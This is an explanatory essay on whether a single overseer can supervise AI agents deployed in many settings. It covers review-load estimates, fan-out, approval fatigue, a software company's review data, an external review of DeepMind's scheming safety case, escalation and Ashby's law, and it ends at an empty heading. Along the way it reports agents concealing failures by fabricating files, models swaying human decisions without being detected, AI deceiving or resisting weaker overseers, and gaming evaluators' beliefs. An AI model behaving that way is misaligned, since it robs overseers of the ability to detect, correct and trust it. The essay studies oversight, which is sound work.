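# Can a single overseer keep pace with a superintelligence deployed in many settings at once?

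## The argument that one overseer cannot keep up

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and correcting the system when it is not. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. When a system gives one answer at a time to one user, oversight can be as simple as a person reading the answer. A common argument in AI safety is that such oversight no longer works once the system is more capable than its overseer and acts in many places at once.

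An overseer is the person, team or other AI system that judges an AI system's behaviour and can correct it. A deployment is one running use of the system, and a model can have millions at once. A setting is a kind of use with its own users, rules and facts, such as one hospital's records or one firm's code. The number of deployments and the number of settings can grow separately. For example, a million copies of one shop's customer-service assistant are a million deployments in a single setting.

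*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. No such system exists yet, so all the evidence on overseeing one comes from weaker systems. Parts of the argument do not depend on superintelligence, because a large number of fast, fairly ordinary agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions) is enough to overwhelm a human reviewer.

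Writers on the subject often treat "oversight" and "control" as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how the management and AI literatures use the two words and proposed distinguishing them by time and purpose. Control is meant to prevent a failure, either beforehand or at the moment it would happen. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, or works through policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer the next morning is exercising oversight, while software that refuses the transfer is a control. Active oversight combines the two, since the overseer watches for problems as the system runs, which is oversight, and steps in to correct them, which is control.

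Oversight also happens at two stages. During training, the system learns how to behave from the overseer's ratings, so a single rating can shape every later deployment, provided the system generalises from it as the overseer intended. During deployment, the overseer watches the finished system at work, and each check covers only the action being checked.

### From scarce judgement to hard judgement

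*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named the shortage of human judgement "scalable oversight" and listed it among five practical problems that could cause accidents in machine learning systems. It arises when a designer knows how to evaluate a system's behaviour properly but lacks the resources to do so often. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. The proper test of its work is how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to run that test for every training example, so the designer relies on easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that check can score well by sweeping the mess under the rug.

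The main remedy in the 2016 paper is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error but sees its score on only a small fraction of its attempts. Amodei and colleagues suggested hiding the score on all but a random 10% of attempts and testing whether the system still learned nearly as quickly. In a more ambitious version, the system requests scores for the attempts it would learn most from. These proposals treat human judgement as sound but scarce. Amodei and colleagues also noted that an agent exploring its surroundings may take too many risky actions for a person to check, or take them too fast. They observed that checking only the dangerous actions would help, but the agent would then need to be a good judge of which actions are dangerous.

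By 2022 the term "scalable oversight" covered a different difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Extra reviewers do not help if none of them can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges for scalable oversight.

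The two difficulties are worth distinguishing because solving one can leave the other unsolved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants for the sake of argument that new methods will let people determine whether any given action of a very powerful system is acceptable. Applying those methods to every action would still be too expensive in training, and even more so in deployment. The effects also differ, since an unreviewed action produces no feedback while a misjudged one produces wrong feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that a system trained on wrong feedback has an incentive to do what the evaluator believes is good, possibly at the expense of what is actually good.

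### The premises

Put together, the two difficulties give an argument with four premises:

1. The system makes more decisions than the overseer can review.
2. Judging a decision takes knowledge of the setting in which the system made it, and the overseer lacks that knowledge for many settings.
3. Some decisions are too hard for the overseer to judge, even with enough time and all the local facts.
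4. A failure that the overseer misses can do great harm.

The conclusion is that a single overseer cannot keep the system's behaviour within acceptable bounds.

A bad decision can get through if the overseer has too many decisions to review, lacks local knowledge, or finds the decision too difficult to judge. On volume, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that people often automate a task precisely so that nobody has to supervise it constantly, so full review would defeat the purpose even where it was possible. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, describe a case that requires local knowledge. A bank uses agents to take on new clients, and an automated check flags one agent's decision as a possible breach of the rules. Someone must now decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, and a reviewer whose only skill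 is sorting alerts cannot do that.

The argument also depends on the premise that a small number of decisions could do serious damage. Otherwise, an overseer could judge a few decisions, correct the system's average behaviour and tolerate the remaining errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that limited, expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, but warns of rare failures, especially where the system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Baum and colleagues worry that an agent can take a stream of minor actions whose total effect is severe and becomes visible only afterwards. Srikumar and Nguyen report an actual but milder case from March 2026, in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. How well the premise holds depends on what the system is for. Manheim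 and Homewood give a text-adventure game as an example of a use that arguably needs no oversight at all.

### How large the load can be

The number of reviewers needed at any moment is roughly the number of agents running, times the actions each takes per hour, times the hours it takes to review one action.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the maker of the Claude models published in September 2026, supplies a real figure for the number of agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to the Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The other two figures are assumptions, and the result is an illustration, not a description of how the company works. Suppose each agent takes 20 actions an hour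 and a person needs 30 seconds to review one:

30,000 agents × 20 actions per hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour = 5,000 reviewers

That is 5,000 people reading around the clock. If each worked a 40-hour week, the company would have to employ about 21,000 readers for one internal platform.

Twenty actions an hour is probably too low. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 1 billion agent decisions were analysed in August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents running around the clock, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, and the number of reviewers needed rises to roughly 11,000. The 30 seconds per action is also a guess. It is generous for checking that an agent opened a file, but far too short for checking a rewrite of code the reviewer has never seen. At five minutes an action, the original estimate of 5,000 reviewers becomes 50,000. Nobody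 staffs review on this scale, and review becomes difficult at a much smaller one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their own agents produce.

### What "single" can mean

A single overseer may be one person, or one organisation with a large staff but one set of standards and one final judgement. It may also be one process, such as an AI model that reviews other models' work, which can run in as many copies as its owner can pay for. The argument's premises do not hold equally well for all three.

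| Premise | One person | One organisation | One process in many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many decisions | Holds | Holds if agents multiply faster than staff | Fails if a copy can check every agent at bearable cost |
| Too little local knowledge | Holds | Weaker, since it can hire specialists | Weaker, if each copy has access to local records |
| Decisions too hard to judge | Holds | Holds for whatever no employee can judge | Holds while the process is less capable than the system |
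| Missed failures do great harm | Holds where stakes are high | Holds where stakes are high | Holds where stakes are high, and one blind spot can recur in every copy |

The argument is almost impossible to answer if the overseer is a lone human, but few people propose that a lone human should oversee a superintelligence. An organisation can hire people to provide more time and expertise, though the need to coordinate them offsets part of the gain. The specialist who knows the hospital ward, for example, seldom has the final say, so somebody has to pass the relevant facts to the person who does.

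The argument changes most when the overseer is a process that can be copied. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a fast-growing practice of handing oversight to a cheaper AI system, which can cover far more cases than people can. Such a judge is less accurate than expensive oversight and will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. Copying the judge therefore allows more cases to be reviewed, but it doesn't help with reasoning that a single copy cannot follow.

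### Two hidden premises

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if oversight has to inspect each decision and the overseer's capacity is fixed. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and most of the research on the subject is an attempt to show that one or the other is false.

Anthropic uses automated monitoring instead of having people inspect every action. One monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, Mint reports, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. If the human reviewers in the calculation above looked only at blocked actions, they would have about 13 to review each hour. Even at a full hour per action, that would take 13 reviewers instead of 5,000. But they would never see a harmful action that the monitor let through, and a low blocking rate could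 mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a good deal. Reviewing a random sample of decisions is another way to avoid reading them all.

Baum and colleagues propose shifting human effort to before the agent starts work. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she reviews the general pattern once a month, she will find out too late that it has disclosed something confidential. They propose that she set out a "normative agenda" in advance, with the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within and the conditions for stopping to ask her. Afterwards she inspects what happened and revises the agenda. They call this anticipatory oversight and present it as a complement to intervention during the work.

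Limits set in advance can reduce the overseer's work only as far as people can specify good behaviour beforehand. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this is very far for open-ended systems. They argue that such limits can replace a human watcher only where engineers have formalised the relevant systems and scenarios, as they do for a fuel-injection pump. A correspondence agent works in a much less orderly setting. The stop-and-ask conditions are meant to cover what the rules leave out, but the agent has to recognise when a condition applies. Oversight then still depends on the agent's judgement, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016.

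Some direct evidence counts against the assumption that an overseer's capacity is fixed. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks that human specialists could do but unaided non-specialists and the AI models of the time could not. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done by themselves. The experiment was modest, using 2022 models and questions whose answers specialists already knew, but it shows that a system the overseer cannot fully trust can still improve the overseer's ability.

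Several methods try to push that effect much further:

- Debate: two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.
- Amplification: an overseer splits a question into parts and gives the parts to AI helpers.
- Recursive reward modelling: people train AI assistants on easier tasks, use them to help judge harder ones, and repeat.
- Nested oversight: each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

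Those who believe that oversight can grow with the system are largely the people who developed these methods. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes it as the most widely known of the methods. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a form of amplification the same year, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out the programme for reward modelling. Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote the 2016 paper that named the problem. Their methods mainly address decisions that are too hard to judge. They can at first make the volume of work harder to manage, because a debate or a tree of sub-questions takes more work than a single reading, and that extra work is repeated for every decision reviewed this way.

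Zeng and colleagues argue that no form of external oversight will be enough on its own, because a superintelligence would exceed human capacity to supervise it and might deceive weaker overseers or resist being taught by them. They would keep external oversight, with humans making the ultimate decisions and automated evaluation supporting them, but would add "intrinsic alignment". This means building self-awareness, empathy and an understanding of other minds into AI systems while people can still control them, so that the systems care about human well-being unprompted. Humans and AI would then shape their shared values together, which is the "co-alignment" in the paper's title. If this worked, the number of unreviewed decisions would matter much less. So far, the evidence comes from early studies in which agents put others' interests before their own in dilemmas, which is far from testing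 a superintelligence at work in a hospital or a bank. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a system good at understanding other minds could use that skill to deceive its overseers. An overseer would therefore have to judge whether the intrinsic alignment had taken hold, which would be very hard.

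## How many AI agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number "fan-out" and derive it from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get the robot going again, which includes working out what situation it is in and deciding what it should do next. The formula is:

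number supervised = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an AI agent can work for 10 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of a person's attention, that person has time to attend to five other agents while it works. One person can therefore supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 agents.

This is looser oversight than the load calculation was based on, because the person checks each agent from time to time instead of reading every action. Anthropic's figures imply that an agent makes about 45 decisions an hour, so an agent left unchecked for ten minutes makes seven or eight.

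A more capable agent can usually work alone for longer, which raises the estimate of how many agents one person can supervise. But the time an agent can work alone is not independent of the time a person must spend on it. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and then works by itself for a long period. If writing the instructions takes long enough, the user is worse off than with a simpler robot. The same could happen with an AI agent that works unattended for a day but needs a very detailed brief.

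### Waiting and switching

The estimate of six leaves the user no spare time, because six agents at 2 minutes each fill the 12-minute cycle. It works only if the agents need attention at evenly spaced moments. When two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators controlling several drones, therefore added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. With an average wait of 2 minutes, the estimate falls from 6 to 10 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5.

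An agent that stops while it waits for its supervisor gets less done, but if it keeps acting, its mistakes can accumulate until someone checks on it.

Switching between agents also takes time, because the user has to work out what each one has been doing. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They add that switching takes longer when the robots are of different kinds, since the user must also recall what each kind can do. Working across varied settings should slow down people who supervise AI agents in a similar way. It is easier to switch between two agents that update patient records than between one that updates patient records and one that works on payment software. If the variety raises interaction time from 2 minutes to 3, and the average wait is still 2 minutes, the estimate drops to 3 agents.

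Real robot teams have ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. The models also tend to describe easier cases. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assumed identical robots working on independent tasks and noted that mixed teams would raise further issues. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its new model is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. The simple formula is therefore better for seeing what limits a supervisor than for predicting how many agents a particular person can handle.

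Fan-out also measures how many agents a person can keep productive, which may be far more than the number they can oversee. A user who approves every request unread has an interaction time close to zero and so a very large fan-out. Neglect time has a similar weakness because it depends on someone's judgment of whether the work is still acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be doing well because it is quickly approaching its target, but is about to enter a dead end. An AI agent can likewise finish its tasks on time while breaking a rule that nobody is checking.

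### Attention and skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

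Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents and describe several ways supervision can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests. Skill loss happens more slowly, as people who no longer do a job themselves get worse at judging whether it has been done well, and newcomers may never learn to judge it.

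Some of these claims rest on better evidence than others. Research on many kinds of automated system provides evidence of automation bias. Studies also find that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Research found that experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that supervising agents is dull and hard to concentrate on comes largely from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent.

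Mitchell and colleagues use these findings to argue their central claim, that overseeing AI agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires. No study they describe follows a group of agent supervisors for years and measures the decline. They also propose a more speculative feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, and the developer counts those approvals as successes when training the next version. The new version therefore learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful reading even less likely. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it.

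One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it would take a long-term study to establish whether people will adapt.

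Organisations could gather some of the missing evidence by planting known mistakes in an agent's output and recording how many the reviewer catches, perhaps comparing the first hour of a shift with the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. These measures may well help, but most of them take time, so a person who follows them will supervise fewer agents.

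### What happened at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to human review when AI-written work increased quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

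The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The monthly number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The changes also became larger, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
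| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers can carefully review only a fixed number and check the rest more lightly. But the data don't show how closely anyone read, and reviewers may have read carefully even when they approved without comment.

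He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. These pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came from reviewers' workload rather than extra corrections.

The company didn't see an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the view that less human review must quickly lead to failures, but these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that a sudden drop in quality is unlikely.

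Data from one firm can show that human review failed to keep pace with AI output there and how the firm responded, but not how common this is. There was no similar company without the target to compare it with. The firm also deliberately sent more code through automated review and approval, so the decline in human review was partly a policy choice, and the data do not separate that choice from fatigue or overload. The firm was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for the tools. A hospital or bank that had to obtain human approval might slow its agents down instead of automating review.

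*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar pressures among other developers. They said that the number, size and quality of pull requests in AI-assisted work, along with pressure to be productive, increased the burden of review, which could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms have stopped trying to keep up. StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

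### How users of coding agents give approval

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving any action by hand in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the same research.

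The rise could be partly or wholly due to approval fatigue. But Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, and Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) that some of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. jc-aiwiki reports that the rate rises from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among those with more experience. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. Or they may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Neither figure shows how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

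In the same research, a typical agent turn, meaning one stretch of work between a user's messages, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These run lengths differ from the neglect times in the fan-out formula, because an agent that runs for 45 minutes may have gone wrong after five.

Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If long exposure does weaken attention or skill, many people are already getting that exposure.

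### Whether companies will oversee AI as they oversee staff

A company might expect to oversee its AI agents at least as well as it oversees its employees. Google DeepMind relied on this idea in a 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One step was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini was not.

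Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their team of six worked on it about a day a week over three months. They found that DeepMind had not given evidence for the comparison with employees, and that the comparison was weak in several respects.

Ordinary oversight doesn't always prevent people from causing severe harm. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. This was an accident, so we can learn little from it about a system that tries to hide what it is doing. But it shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do great damage before anyone stops it.

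Barrett and colleagues also doubt that companies will watch agents as closely as they watch people, because lighter checks save money and people relax as they come to trust a system. The reviewers expected that human review would not keep pace with AI output. This was a judgement, but He and colleagues found the same thing at their software company.

AI systems are harder to oversee than employees because they work faster and produce more, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. They can also influence the people who check them. In one DeepMind test, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

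DeepMind had acknowledged several of these differences itself. Barrett and colleagues showed that the company had not justified its assumption about human oversight. It had not specified who would review the system's work or how quickly they could intervene, and without those details nobody can estimate how many agents the reviewers could handle. The external review doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous, and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model.

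Military planners have a similar gap. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warned that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. Agents can leave operators with a poorer understanding of the system and less time to intervene. The review did not assess how well people can supervise such agents, because that requires experiments with human operators, which were outside the methods it covered.

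### Showing people only the cases that need them

A common reply is that people don't have to watch every agent, because the system can bring them only the cases that need human judgement. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats overseeing many agents as a problem of dividing scarce attention. His escalation policies, like Baum and colleagues' stop-and-ask conditions, specify when an agent should consult a person. Designing them requires weighing the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent continue.

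Escalation can greatly increase the number of agents one person can supervise. If an agent needs help only once in an eight-hour day and each case takes 10 minutes, the formula gives 480 ÷ 10 + 1 = 49 agents. That is about eight times the original estimate, even though each interaction takes five times as long.

The catch is that something else must choose the cases correctly. A bad decision gets corrected only if it reaches the person and the person recognises it as bad:

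share of bad decisions caught = share escalated × share of those that the person recognises

If the system escalates 80% of the bad decisions to a person who recognises 90% of those, that person catches 72% of all bad decisions. Hiring more or better reviewers can't raise that share above 80%, because reviewers never see the other 20%.

Olsen and Goodrich describe the same difficulty with robots. An interface can show the user each robot in turn, which spares the user from choosing but may leave an urgent case waiting. It can let the user pick, which takes more time as the number of robots grows. Or it can send the user to the robot that seems to need the most attention. If the software judges that need badly, the result may be worse than taking turns. They compare this to a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees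 trees waving in the car park. Even with automatic selection, switching takes time and effort, and a person who doesn't know why the software picked a case may take longer to understand it.

The agent could choose what its overseer reviews, but oversight would then depend on the judgement of an agent that may be trying to hide something. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will overlook could hide bad behaviour.

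The other option is a separate automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that such a check would replace manual approval of individual actions by default for most Claude Code subscription types. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach. In Anthropic's own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

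This is the best support here for the reply, because it compares the automated check with the people who would otherwise do the job, who may be tired or in a hurry. But it is a company's test of its own product, and a dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than a poor decision that looks routine. The check can also block an action instead of escalating it, and if the agent then finds another way, the user may never have to make a decision.

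Escalation could also make the loss of skill worse. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases gets little practice on ordinary ones and may forget what normal work looks like in that setting. Adding some routine cases and planted errors would give the reviewer practice and show whether they are still paying attention, but it would leave less time for the escalated cases.

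## What an overseer must know about each setting

The right reviewer can see a bad decision in time to stop it and still let it through, because they don't know the facts that make it bad. A dose that suits most patients may be dangerous for one, and a nurse on the ward may be the only person who knows why.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of this difficulty in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which argued against central economic planning. He wrote that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people, changes all the time, and loses much of its value when condensed into statistics for a planner. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, and he thought prices gave them the information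 they needed from elsewhere in compressed form. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its users need to know that it costs more, but they don't need to know why.

An AI overseer can read a hospital's records in bulk more easily than Hayek's planner could. But it has no such advantage with facts that nobody wrote down. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives examples from programming, such as why a program limits how many times it retries a failed request, which team owns a piece of data, and which approach colleagues tried and rejected. A more capable agent can work out more of this from the code, but some decisions leave no trace there.

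Written knowledge also goes out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub and found that about 49% had a file briefing AI agents on the project. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how one interprets a reference. These broken references suggest that an overseer can't simply trust the local notes, though they don't necessarily mean the instructions are wrong.

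### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The problems an overseer faces determine how much it must know and how many different things it must be able to do. W. Ross Ashby made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control. In its terms, an overseer is a regulator, meaning anything that holds some quantity within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does. The disturbances it faces are the ways an AI system's work can go wrong, and its responses are what it can do about them.

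Ashby describes a game played on a table. The disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He leaves out tables in which the same outcome appears twice in one column. In the tables that remain, no response gives the same result against two different disturbances, so the regulator has to know which disturbance it faces. With r disturbances and c responses, the law is:

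number of different outcomes ≥ r ÷ c

Suppose a regulator has four responses to eight disturbances and wants the same outcome every time, but no response gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. The regulator can get the outcome it wants against at most four disturbances, by using a different response for each. Against a fifth, it has to reuse a response, which gives a different outcome. There are therefore at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes. If only one is acceptable, the regulator fails against at least four of the eight disturbances.

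The law also has a form that uses entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain something is. Write H(D), H(R) and H(O) for the entropy of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. When no column repeats an outcome, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance. The response and outcome together must therefore carry at least as much information as the disturbance:

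H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, and four responses have at most 2 bits. That leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the same as in a fair coin toss.

The two forms can give different answers when some disturbances are rare. Suppose one of the eight occurs 93% of the time and the other seven 1% each. The entropy of the disturbance is then about 0.56 bits, so the entropy form no longer guarantees that any uncertainty remains. The counting form still guarantees at least two outcomes. The counting form is the better guide where a single failure could do great harm, because entropy gives little weight to a rare catastrophe.

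Ashby's theorem requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates only if a single outcome is acceptable and no response works against two disturbances. If two outcomes are acceptable, four responses may be enough for eight disturbances. A stop button that always leaves the system in a safe state would be enough by itself. People often quote a stronger version of the law that leaves out these conditions, such as the one in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*.

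An overseer has to tell two situations apart only if they call for different responses. One of Ashby's exercises on regulation illustrates this with a butler who is expecting one of three guests and has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. Sherry suits both men, so the butler needs to find out only whether the guest is Mrs B.

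Control requires more than having enough responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements: having enough responses, called requisite variety; being able to set and change goals; having a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; and keeping the goals of a system's parts sufficiently aligned. The paper also counts reaction time as part of variety, so an overseer that knows the right response but can't apply it in time lacks requisite variety.

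### Whether an overseer needs a model of the system

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to offer a more direct argument that overseers need detailed knowledge. If the claim in its title is true, an overseer of thousands of settings would appear to need a model of each one.

Their theorem is narrower than the title. They define an optimal regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, and they prove that the simplest such regulator follows a mapping from the system's states to its own responses, so that each state always gets the same response. If a regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using the response whose outcome was already more common slightly more often, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a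 given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

A mapping can be very crude. Giving every guest sherry, for example, is a mapping from guests to drinks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that the researchers who proved a recent theorem on world models reject Conant and Ashby's interpretation of their 1970 result. In their view, that result shows only that an agent that minimises entropy always responds to the same state in the same way. Low entropy is an odd standard for oversight, because a system that fails identically every time has an outcome entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore doesn't show that an overseer must understand everything about a hospital before it can oversee an agent there.

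Conant and Ashby's distinction between two kinds of regulation is more useful here. An error-controlled regulator reacts only after something has gone wrong, whereas a cause-controlled one senses the cause beforehand. For example, a cow has a reflex that warms its blood after the blood has cooled, but normally its skin detects cold air first and its body produces heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby state that error control can be only partly successful, while control by causes could in principle be perfect. An overseer that sees only an agent's results is relying on error control, so its correction comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

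### What the agent knows about its own action

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind debate and amplification, called a related difficulty the informed oversight problem. To judge an action, an overseer has to know whatever the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good. Being more capable than the agent doesn't guarantee that knowledge. In his example, an agent plagiarizes part of a story from an obscure book. The agent knows where the passage came from, but even a much smarter overseer might have to search everything ever published to find out. If the overseer doesn't find the source, training rewards the agent for copying.

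With many agents, the knowledge an overseer needs may be spread across several places. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes an organisation in which one agent can read confidential documents about a deal and another can send messages to a trading desk. The rules allow both actions, and there is a breach only if information from the documents ended up in a message. An overseer that examined either agent separately would find nothing wrong. It also couldn't tell whether there was a breach from a log of every action, with its time and whether the rules allowed it.

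Janssen argues that the record must also show what legal category the information belonged to and how one event led to the other. He considers these necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain both and still be false or incomplete. Tracking may also fail if an agent summarises a document in a way that loses the link to its source. He plans to test the idea by giving different kinds of record to panels of experts, but has not reported results. The argument is convincing for logs that lack this information. Its practical importance depends on how many companies keep such logs, and Janssen accepts that the point would be trivial if existing records already held the information.

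### What AI judges miss without local facts

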